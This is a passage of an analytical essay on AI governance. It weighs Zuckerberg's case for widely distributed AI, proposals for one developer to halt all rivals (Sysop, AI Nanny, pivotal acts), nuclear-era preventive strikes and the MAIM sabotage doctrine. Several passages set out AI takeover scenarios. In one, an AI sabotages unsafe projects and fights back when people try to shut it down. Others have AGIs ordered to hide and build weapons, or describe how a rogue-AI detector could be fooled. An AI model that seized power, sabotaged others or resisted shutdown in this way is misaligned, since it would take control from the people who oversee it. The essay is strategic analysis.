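Zuckerberg also says laboratories should watch a self-improving AI's objectives carefully, and should "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could lose the United States its lead. A company that believed this would find it hard to slow down in response to an ambiguous warning sign, particularly if it wasn't sure its competitors would too.

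### Objections from Wroe, Newton and Aguirre

Zuckerberg assumes that distributing AI widely will lead to a stable balance. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, replies that nothing guarantees this. Strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear powers could coexist stably, and Zuckerberg's balance would have 8.3 billion players. The comparison is a good objection to relying on agents to keep one another in check, but a weaker objection to hardening software, because a hospital that has fixed its software doesn't need to deter anyone.

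Wroe also doubts that the world would reach a balance without first going through a period of "cyber and other security carnage". The early access for government that Meta's essay proposes would certainly help here. However, a checkpoint from the middle of training will often be weaker than the finished model, so defenders might search for flaws with a worse tool than attackers would have a few months later. The government would also concentrate on critical systems, but many targets are small organisations that nobody has classed as critical.

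Wroe's most damaging objection concerns biology. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that in July Zuckerberg wanted broad access to AI to deal with cyber risks, but governments and other institutions to coordinate its responsible deployment for threats such as biological ones. Wroe argues that if the strategy needs an exemption for the most dangerous use, it can't be very reliable for more immediate risks either.

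In August, Zuckerberg argued that laboratories should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and that governments should approve new treatments faster and restrict the production and distribution of harmful materials. He expects restricting materials to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also said that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He thinks the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to emerge.

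Treating biology differently is reasonable, since patching a computer is much easier than vaccinating a population. So Wroe's inference from biology to cybersecurity doesn't quite follow. But he is right that the protection in biology doesn't come from the balance of power. It comes from restrictions on materials and on what models will do, which would be just as useful if only three companies had advanced AI.

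Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects to the idea of adjusting later, complaining that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that nobody can "iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Waiting for harmful examples is sensible when the early ones are small, but it fails if the first one kills millions of people. The decades without such an attack are weak evidence of what will happen once AI makes one much easier.

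More broadly, Newton criticises Zuckerberg for turning AI safety into a question of who holds power, when developers have yet to show that they can control the systems at all. Newton cites break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, makes a similar point in Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). After incidents involving AI models, including one of Meta's, he asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to arrange a pause in the development of advanced AI.

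Meta replies that widespread use will show whether the problem has been solved. Zuckerberg reasons that people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. But people can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. Users can easily tell whether an agent has ordered the right ingredients, but not how it would behave if it had a chance to escape their control. Alignment to individuals also doesn't prevent misuse, unless the "legal and safety boundaries" that Zuckerberg mentions hold.

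Aguirre's objection applies at least as strongly to a leading developer that wants to police everyone else. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a company that keeps one to itself can't control it either. Zuckerberg has good reason to say that concentrating AI doesn't make it safe, but his case that distributing it does is much weaker.

His analogy to open-source software is also misleading. Millions of people inspecting open-source software can find its mistakes, but as Wroe points out, the main worry about open-weight models is deliberate misuse. Well-meaning users can't restore safeguards that a criminal has removed from his own copy. Open models may still help defenders repair other software, but the security record of open-source software is weak evidence about whether releasing a powerful model is safe.

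### Commercial interests on both sides

Meta would profit from much of what Zuckerberg recommends. Platformer lists faster data centre construction, export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Chan and Ortutay report that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta therefore has obvious reasons to want the leaders' advantages spread more widely.

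Meta's position has also changed. Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was citing the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution. A year later, he told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss (*Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, 2026). Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day he published the essay.

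The laboratories that favour more restricted access also have a commercial interest, because they sell access to closed models and rules that made open models harder to release would remove cheap competitors. LeCun made a similar argument when he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering and lobbying that could leave a few companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) offers a commercial explanation for Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly: the model is very expensive to run, Anthropic doesn't appear to have the resources for a general release, and hints of dangerous capabilities can raise a company's valuation. Journalists can have ties to the laboratories too, and Newton discloses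 that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

None of this shows that anyone is wrong, but Meta's interest is relevant to whether its plan would distribute power. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone’s hands* notes that access to Meta's AI wouldn't give users control over its infrastructure, safeguards or limits. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. If Meta supplied most of the world's agents, one flaw or one change by the company could affect billions of them at once, and they would be poorly placed to check Meta.

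## Proposals for the first developer to stop all others

Zuckerberg wants to keep any single AI from outweighing all the others, but an older line of thought regards such an AI as the best protection available, as long as careful people build it first. Its supporters want the first developer of very capable AI to act on such a scale that nobody can build a catastrophic system afterwards. They don't expect a leader to deal with dangerous systems one by one as they appear.

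### The Sysop and the deck of cards

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described an early proposal of this kind, the Sysop Scenario, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. "Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer system. In the scenario, a benevolent superintelligence becomes, in effect, the operating system of the solar system. People can generally do what they like with the matter they own, but if someone tries, for example, to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt fails, much as an illegal operation fails on a computer.

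Yudkowsky imagined a world without a Sysop, in which each new superintelligence runs its own territory by its own rules. Most of them are good, but he argued that sooner or later one would be an aggressor and take over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over the cards in a deck until the ace of spades appears. The earlier calculation, in which a hundred risks of 1 per cent combine into a 63 per cent risk of catastrophe, uses the same reasoning.

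Yudkowsky thought perfect defences would create an even worse moral problem, rather than make a Sysop unnecessary. A ruler behind such defences could create and torture countless conscious beings, and nobody outside could intervene. This worry goes well beyond the claim about leading developers, which is about protecting outsiders. But it means some people would want suppression even if hardening worked perfectly.

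He listed several objections, including that nobody can be trusted with so much power and that it is unsafe to depend entirely on one system. He treated these as factual claims for the AI to assess. If they were true, a properly designed AI would decide not to become a Sysop, so its programmers wouldn't have to settle the question. He also argued that humans abuse power because they evolved to do so, and that an AI need not share this tendency. He therefore saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to race towards superintelligence and as much power as it could get, though he admitted that this assumed power corrupts only humans.

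This makes the AI's own character the only restraint on it. That is enough if the designers succeed, but nobody could restrain the Sysop if they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic. *The Sysop and the Cassandra (2025)*, a blog post by someone who recalls attending Yudkowsky's first public talk, contrasts the Sysop with Yudkowsky's current call for a global ban on superintelligence.

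### Singletons and the AI Nanny

A Sysop would be one kind of singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) specified that this decision-maker can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security.

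Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races. The main drawback is that a bad one would be very hard to escape. When a single country adopts ruinous policies, some of its people can emigrate, other countries can intervene, and better-run societies can serve as models for reform. A bad singleton would leave no society outside its control, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom also warned that forming a singleton by force could be costly and risky while other powers were still strong. But he expected that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up.

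A more modest proposal would only buy time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wondered whether "some form of AI Nanny" might be the best path forward. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. It would either prevent the Singularity for ever or delay it until people understood how to go through it well. (The Singularity is the point at which intelligence greater than ours starts to change the world in ways we can't predict.)

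According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, the Nanny would reinterpret its goals when humans asked it to, prevent any technology that would hinder it, and hand control to another AI at a set time. The time limit is attractive because neither a Sysop nor a singleton has to end. But a Nanny that prevented every technology that could hinder it would leave people no way to remove it if it refused to hand over control.

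According to the same entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, people would have to do nearly all of that work before a Nanny could give them more time for it.

### Bostrom on why a leader might hold back

A leader could have the power to stop everybody else and not use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what might restrain a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage, using the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 as a rough comparison.

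Uncertainty about success is one restraint. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, even when they overthrow the old order, so people hesitate before an irreversible act without precedent. They also dislike risking what they already have. Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a one in ten chance of expanding it tenfold.

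Moral limits are another. Some people refuse to do certain things however good the consequences. Others accept an outcome that is good enough, or do what they think their role requires.

Internal disagreement could also restrain a group that is able to seize power. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Everyone in the original group therefore has some reason to uphold the existing rules, because almost anyone could be in the next minority. Finally, the drawbacks of a takeover might outweigh its benefits.

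Bostrom thought these restraints might be much weaker for a superintelligent AI. It might value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, so a gamble on controlling the world could look worthwhile. It might have no moral prohibitions. It could probably predict the results of a takeover more accurately and carry one out more easily. If it were a single unified agent, it wouldn't have to fear an internal coup.

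This argument is about what an AI might be like. Developers could try to build one with firm prohibitions, and many copies of an AI might have coordination problems of their own. But the contrast between a hesitant human organisation and a less hesitant AI is a problem for anyone who relies on a leading developer to stop the others. Caution makes a human organisation safer to trust with such power but also less likely to act, as Byrnes said of responsible actors generally. Handing the decision to an AI could remove that hesitation even where it was well founded.

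### The argument for a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the first people to build AGI would have to perform a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents others from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. He uses this example as a placeholder and doesn't recommend it. He describes it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need.

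The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The ability to build very capable AI will spread.
2. One careless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. Persuasion and law are too slow to stop every such builder.
4. Therefore the first careful builder must stop the others.

The first step holds only if nobody can control the supply of what builders need. In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024), one participant argued that governments could pause AI for decades by controlling only the most advanced chip manufacturing. Under this proposal, an international treaty would require new chips to stop working unless they regularly received fresh certificates. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, doubted that this would stop a technically skilled state from using chips it physically possessed. He also expected better algorithms to make existing chips sufficient.

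The second step holds only if attack is so much easier than defence that a stronger, careful AI can't contain a careless builder's system. A commenter on Andrew Critch's essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) asked why the leading project couldn't simply make people more resilient. The project could supply vaccines, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, and help rivals reach agreements while its own lead grew. This approach looks more promising for software than for biology, where attackers may already have the advantage.

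The third step, that governments would act too slowly, depends on how soon the careless builder would follow. Yudkowsky imagined Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world six months after a more careful developer declined to act, or an open-source project doing so a year later if someone stopped Facebook. Few legislatures could respond in that time, let alone most of the world's governments. But if dangerous capabilities emerged gradually, governments might have years of warning.

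Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if the careful builder can stop everyone else without causing the catastrophe itself. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that nothing powerful enough to prevent every other AGI is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". The builder would therefore have to align a very powerful system, probably on its first attempt and with rivals close behind.

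The builder must also be right that it is the careful one and that the danger is real. Every builder that accepts the argument that the first careful builder should act will be tempted to see itself as that builder. Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories could each perform a pivotal act, and each had a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that it must. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would act by mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

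### What planning such an act would do to a laboratory

Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that a later project would probably build unsafe AGI if the world allowed it. He rejects the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to destroy other groups' hardware. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential people who had not believed they were possible, and those people can help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

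This answer depends on outsiders responding to the evidence. One commenter complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because people who favour a pivotal act usually believe that they can't persuade the United Nations to care. Another pointed out that many supporters think a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but that regulation is even less likely to. These replies have some force, because Critch shows that an alternative exists but not that it would work in time.

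His other objection is more original because it applies even if nobody carries out the plan. Suppose a laboratory intends to shut down its competitors by hacking into their systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, running automated media campaigns against them, or threatening to do so. Employees leave and talk, so other laboratories learn of the intention. They have reason to fear for their property, and even for their physical safety if an attack goes wrong. They stop cooperating, take more risks to get to AGI first, and may prepare a pivotal act of their own. They also have an incentive to attack the first laboratory before it is ready.

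The plan could also damage the laboratory from within. It would need staff who are willing to violate other people's boundaries for what they see as the greater good, and Critch thinks they would find it hard to trust one another as the team grew. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. If the laboratory built the technology, its staff would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the laboratory down. Critch expects this would make rash decisions more likely.

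He offers no data for these predictions, but the behaviour is familiar among rivals who feel threatened. Keeping the plan secret wouldn't help much, because hundreds of employees would know about it and it would likely leak. Until it leaked, nobody outside could check whether the plan was sensible.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible state is building one unsafely. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and use these weapons themselves.

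### An immune system built by many institutions

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the same kind of change in stages. His example is an "AI immune system". In it, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. If one laboratory imposed this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies and states might design the emitters while others installed them in their own territories.

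Critch admits that this approach would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success. But he thinks it is safer because the world wouldn't change all at once, and easier because the institutions involved wouldn't constantly alarm others.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how the people running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that this "world global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen the example of burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

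He is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion. If one country refuses to install the emitters, the others must either leave a gap or force it to comply. But his reply overlooks a safeguard in Critch's process. Several governments and companies would each have to be persuaded, and any of them could object or stop, whereas nobody has the chance to object if a single laboratory misjudges the danger.

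In the same comments, someone who works on hardware and software systems asked how the immune system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running tests. The commenter also asked whether the system would attack another country's territory if the suspicious computer were in China or Russia, and sketched a design in which a central supervisor accepts only encrypted alerts in a fixed format and humans review each alert before anyone acts. This would make the system much harder to hack, but even without being hacked, it could miss a real rogue AI or report a harmless one.

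Another participant described four ways to run such a detector, all of them bad. If the detector is imprecise, it would shut down harmless computers everywhere when quick to act and miss the rogue AI when slow to act. A precise detector that never receives updates would have to work against AI that didn't exist when its makers finished it. Regular updates would solve that problem, but an attacker could corrupt the updates or the developers who write them.

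A commenter who defended pivotal acts criticized Critch on different grounds, distinguishing a policy that is less likely to cause harm from one that is less likely to be followed by harm. American regulators who restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic prevented faulty tests from doing damage, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Similarly, a careful laboratory that waited for many institutions to agree might cause no harm itself but still be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The commenter wanted people to look openly for pivotal acts less destructive than melting GPUs, instead of treating the subject as villainous.

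Critch's critics and supporters disagree partly because they have different views of how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Adding institutions mostly causes delay if AI becomes catastrophic within months. But if the danger grows over many years, small changes by many people can add up, and people who focus on one decisive act may neglect them.

### Why the first to attack might win

Herd starts from a more optimistic assumption than Yudkowsky. He supposes that developers solve alignment, meaning that AGI reliably follows the instructions of whoever controls it. He also expects capabilities to grow fairly slowly, so the first AGI couldn't release tiny machines to melt every GPU. It would have to sabotage rival projects with ordinary hacking and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

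If the first developer doesn't try to stop the others, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves without human help. Herd worries that one of these people will order an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, develop new weapons, and attack before anyone else does. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. In his version, the players get only one turn, so nobody can punish the first betrayal later.

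Ruthless controllers would have the advantage, because they might order an attack early while ethical ones hesitated to convert the Moon to military production or risk killing millions. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. If each controller had a 2 per cent chance a year of ordering an attack, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 64 per cent with five controllers and about 98 per cent with twenty.

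After two days of discussion, Herd concluded that whoever first controlled AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at considerable risk, because this danger was so obvious. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, use as little force as possible to uphold it, and share the benefits.

One commenter saw a contradiction in the original argument. If the first attack wins and the attacker can keep rivals from coming back, then the attack was itself a pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be very difficult. If no attack can prevent new AGIs from appearing, then attacking first doesn't secure a lasting victory. Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but he worried that decent people would put off using them until the act became bloodier or someone worse used them first. This resolves the contradiction, but the argument now depends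 more on differences in the controllers' character than on any fact about technology.

Other commenters doubted that the attacker would have the advantage. They argued that the defenders would also have AGIs and probably far more resources, and could use self-replicating factories just as well. Herd answered that a ruthless controller would start the factories' exponential growth first, and that releasing a lot of energy is easier than surviving it. But he conceded that the dynamics are complex and the reality is unknown.

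The attacker would also have to stay hidden. One commenter pointed out that an early AGI would probably improve itself by training new versions on large clusters of commercial chips, which are hard to conceal. Herd replied that he meant a later stage, when robots are about as capable as people, which he expected within ten years. Until then, controllers could still find and stop a rival's build-up, and they might also reach an agreement. Another participant thought that peaceful controllers would always outnumber an aggressor and could combine against it. Herd answered that an AGI with its own factories needs no allies, so the threat of losing them wouldn't deter it.

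A more practical objection to his prediction that the first controllers will act is that a pivotal act would be illegal. The commenter who raised it considered companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally law-abiding, and in 2024 saw no sign that any laboratory was planning one. The commenter thought governments were more likely to try, but that they might underestimate a rival's progress or fear starting a war. It was therefore unreasonable, in the commenter's view, to be more than about 80 per cent confident that the United States would block every adversary in time.

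The lack of visible plans is weaker evidence than it seems, since Herd expects people to change their minds only when they have a superhuman AI in front of them. But he gives little reason to think they will then agree on what to do. Bostrom's restraints would still apply to them, and the risk of nuclear war would give them a strong reason to hesitate.

### Blocking rival AI without ruling the world

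A comment on Herd's post points out that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control over the world forever and for merely preventing any other AGI from gaining such control in the foreseeable future. Much of this debate neglects that distinction. The commenter suggested that the second might be much easier.

Only the first clearly fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A developer that only blocked dangerous AI would not control taxes or territory, and governments could carry on much as before. Its AI would also have a narrower task, which might be easier to specify and test. The claim that leading developers would stop dangerous AI does not require them to have any wider control.

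It would still require a great deal of power, because the developer would have to know about every serious AI project in the world, including military ones, and be able to stop those whose owners resisted. Another commenter thought that an AI strong enough to do this could probably also enforce its controllers' rule over everything else. Whether they used it that way would depend on their own restraint, which is a poor safeguard if they are malicious.

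An AI that blocks dangerous projects could also end up ruling without anyone having planned it. In one participant's scenario, an AI sabotages unsafe projects while most of the public doesn't believe in the danger. People become furious and try to shut it down. The AI calculates that humanity may die out if it loses, so it fights back and wins.

Herd's own sketch of a good outcome also moves from blocking other projects to something very close to the Sysop of 2001. A government that controls AGI announces the moratorium and sabotages foreign projects, perhaps with false-flag operations and the assassination of key people. It promises to benefit the whole world, but also uses the AGI to develop its own military technology. Eventually it hands power to an autonomous superintelligence, whose copies watch everyone, everywhere, to make sure nobody builds another.

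## Nuclear monopoly, preventive strikes and the 2025 plan to sabotage AI projects

The United States once held roughly the position that these proposals imagine for the first developer. From July 1945 until August 1949, it was the only country with atomic bombs. It expected the Soviet Union to build them too, but it never used its lead to prevent that, although some prominent people urged it to. When much weaker states later tried to build nuclear weapons, stronger ones sometimes attacked their programmes, with mixed results.

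### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The monopoly gave the United States less power than most people assumed. According to declassified figures, it had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. When the head of the Atomic Energy Commission briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled and ready for use. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee didn't expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

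The United States first tried to reach an agreement, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority with its own inspectors would control all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onwards. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Neither side was willing to move first, because it would have had to rely on the other's word. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

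Some people wanted to use force instead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the best-known supposed advocate of preventive war, mostly proposed an ultimatum. In a letter reproduced in BRACERS, the catalogue of his archives (*BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*), he recalled that when the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's proposals, he had wanted the countries that favoured international control to band together and go to war if the Soviet Union would not join them and "permit inspection". He also warned that compulsory inspection would legally be an act of war.

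*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* concludes that Russell wanted to prevent a war by threatening one, and that he later misdescribed his own statements, which made it look as if he had something to hide. The strongest evidence against him is a remark of 20 November 1948. In Time's wording, he said that the West must either fight a war with Russia "before she has the atom, and win it", or lie down and let Russia govern. Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* gives a milder summary of his argument that year: if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally worse to fight after the Soviet Union had the bomb than before, because a war in which both sides had atomic weapons would last longer and kill more people.

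Many of Russell's contemporaries ignored his conditions. In November 1950, according to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted by 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on "the desirability of a preventive war". The letter supports the reading that he wanted a conditional threat. But anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out, and the Soviet government had already refused inspection once.

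The lead also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. An agency report dated 20 September 1949 repeated both dates, although the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August and an American weather plane had collected radioactive dust from the test on 3 September. The United States could therefore detect an explosion within days, but it had badly misjudged how soon the Soviet programme would produce a bomb. A government that thinks it has four more years will probably put off a decision as terrible as a preventive strike, and a strike may no longer be possible by the time it discovers its mistake.

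Theft had helped the Soviet Union catch up. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on it.

The United States held back for both moral and practical reasons. The Spectator (1947) argued that a peaceful power would have scruples about starting a preventive war, and that guilt over Hiroshima strongly deterred Americans from using the bomb again. NSC-68, a secret review of national security policy from April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't force a surrender. That September, Truman publicly rejected preventive war, a week after his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had suggested one.

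It's hard to tell how much the scruples mattered, because the United States could never have won easily. Bostrom roughly compared this monopoly to the situation in which he thinks a leader might hold back, but the American advantage was well short of decisive. The case is still some evidence against expecting leading developers to stop dangerous AI. The United States was the strongest state in the world, was alarmed about the Soviet Union and had several years to act while only it had nuclear weapons, but it let the Soviet Union build them too.

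### Attacks on weaker states' programmes

The Soviet Union was a great power, but the claim about leading AI developers concerns much smaller actors, so attacks on the nuclear programmes of weaker states are a closer comparison. One example is Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

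| Case | How outsiders detected the programme | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | France had openly sold Iraq the reactor | Disputed; Iraq had no bomb when war and inspections ended its programme in 1991 | 11 deaths, a unanimous condemnation by the UN Security Council, and a larger secret programme |
| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–10 | An exiled opposition group exposed the Natanz site in 2002, and inspectors then visited it | Estimates range from almost none to two years | The program spread to about 100,000 computers, and anyone could study it |
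| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian sites, 2025 | Inspectors and intelligence agencies had watched the main sites for years | American estimates that summer ranged from a few months to two years | A 12-day war, with about 1,000 deaths in Iran and 30 in Israel, and a loss of access for inspectors |
| The United States considers bombing North Korea's Yongbyon site but holds back, 1994 | Inspectors' samples contradicted what North Korea had declared | An agreement froze plutonium production for about eight years | Fuel aid and promised reactors, while North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment |

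The Osirak attack destroyed the reactor and at first looked like a complete success. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit far more money and people to a secret weapons programme. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq would have been more dangerous with a working reactor. Both sides can cite Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991. However, the attack had encouraged Iraq to replace a visible programme with a hidden one, and inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War found a large enrichment effort that they had missed for years.

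Stuxnet is closer to what a leading AI developer might do. It altered the speed of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. American officials told the New York Times that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but sceptics noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at a single site, and would have found it much harder to sabotage a programme whose location they didn't know.

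In June 2025, American aircraft dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian enrichment sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The programme also depended on its stock of highly enriched uranium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated at about 440 kilograms just before the attacks. Afterwards, the agency's inspectors couldn't confirm where it was.

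*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the Trump administration held that it did not need approval from Congress for the attack, and that some members disagreed. A president can at least claim constitutional authority for such an attack, but a company that disabled a foreign laboratory could not.

North Korea shows how a weak state can deter a strong one. In 1994, American planners were confident that they could destroy the reactor at Yongbyon. But if war followed, commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. North Korea could threaten unacceptable losses without a nuclear weapon because its artillery could already reach Seoul. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments negotiated a freeze. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Negotiation therefore delayed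 the programme about as long as any of the attacks did, and perhaps longer, but didn't stop it either.

Stronger states were thus willing to strike when they knew where the target was and expected to survive the response. Even then, strikes usually delayed the danger rather than ending it. The value of a delay depends on how the stronger side uses it, and a leader who sets back a dangerous AI project by a year still has to deal with the next one.

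### Mutual sabotage between great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, applies nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

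Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and perhaps to escape nuclear retaliation.
2. If it lost control of the system instead, its rivals would be in danger too.
3. Rivals can't rely on its promises, so they have a strong motive to stop the project.
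4. They also have the means, because data centres are large, expensive and difficult to hide underground, AI companies' security is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
5. A state that expects sabotage will therefore avoid the most threatening kinds of AI development.

Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by an American research institute, it could extend to physical attacks on computing and energy infrastructure. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

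Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The history of those efforts is therefore more relevant than the Cold War balance MAIM is named after, and it suggests that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it.

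The strategy deals with smaller actors separately, through non-proliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium that governments guard. They want governments to license chip sales, track each high-end chip, and stop smuggling, partly through controls built into the chips. Developers would protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft and use safeguards and customer checks to prevent misuse.

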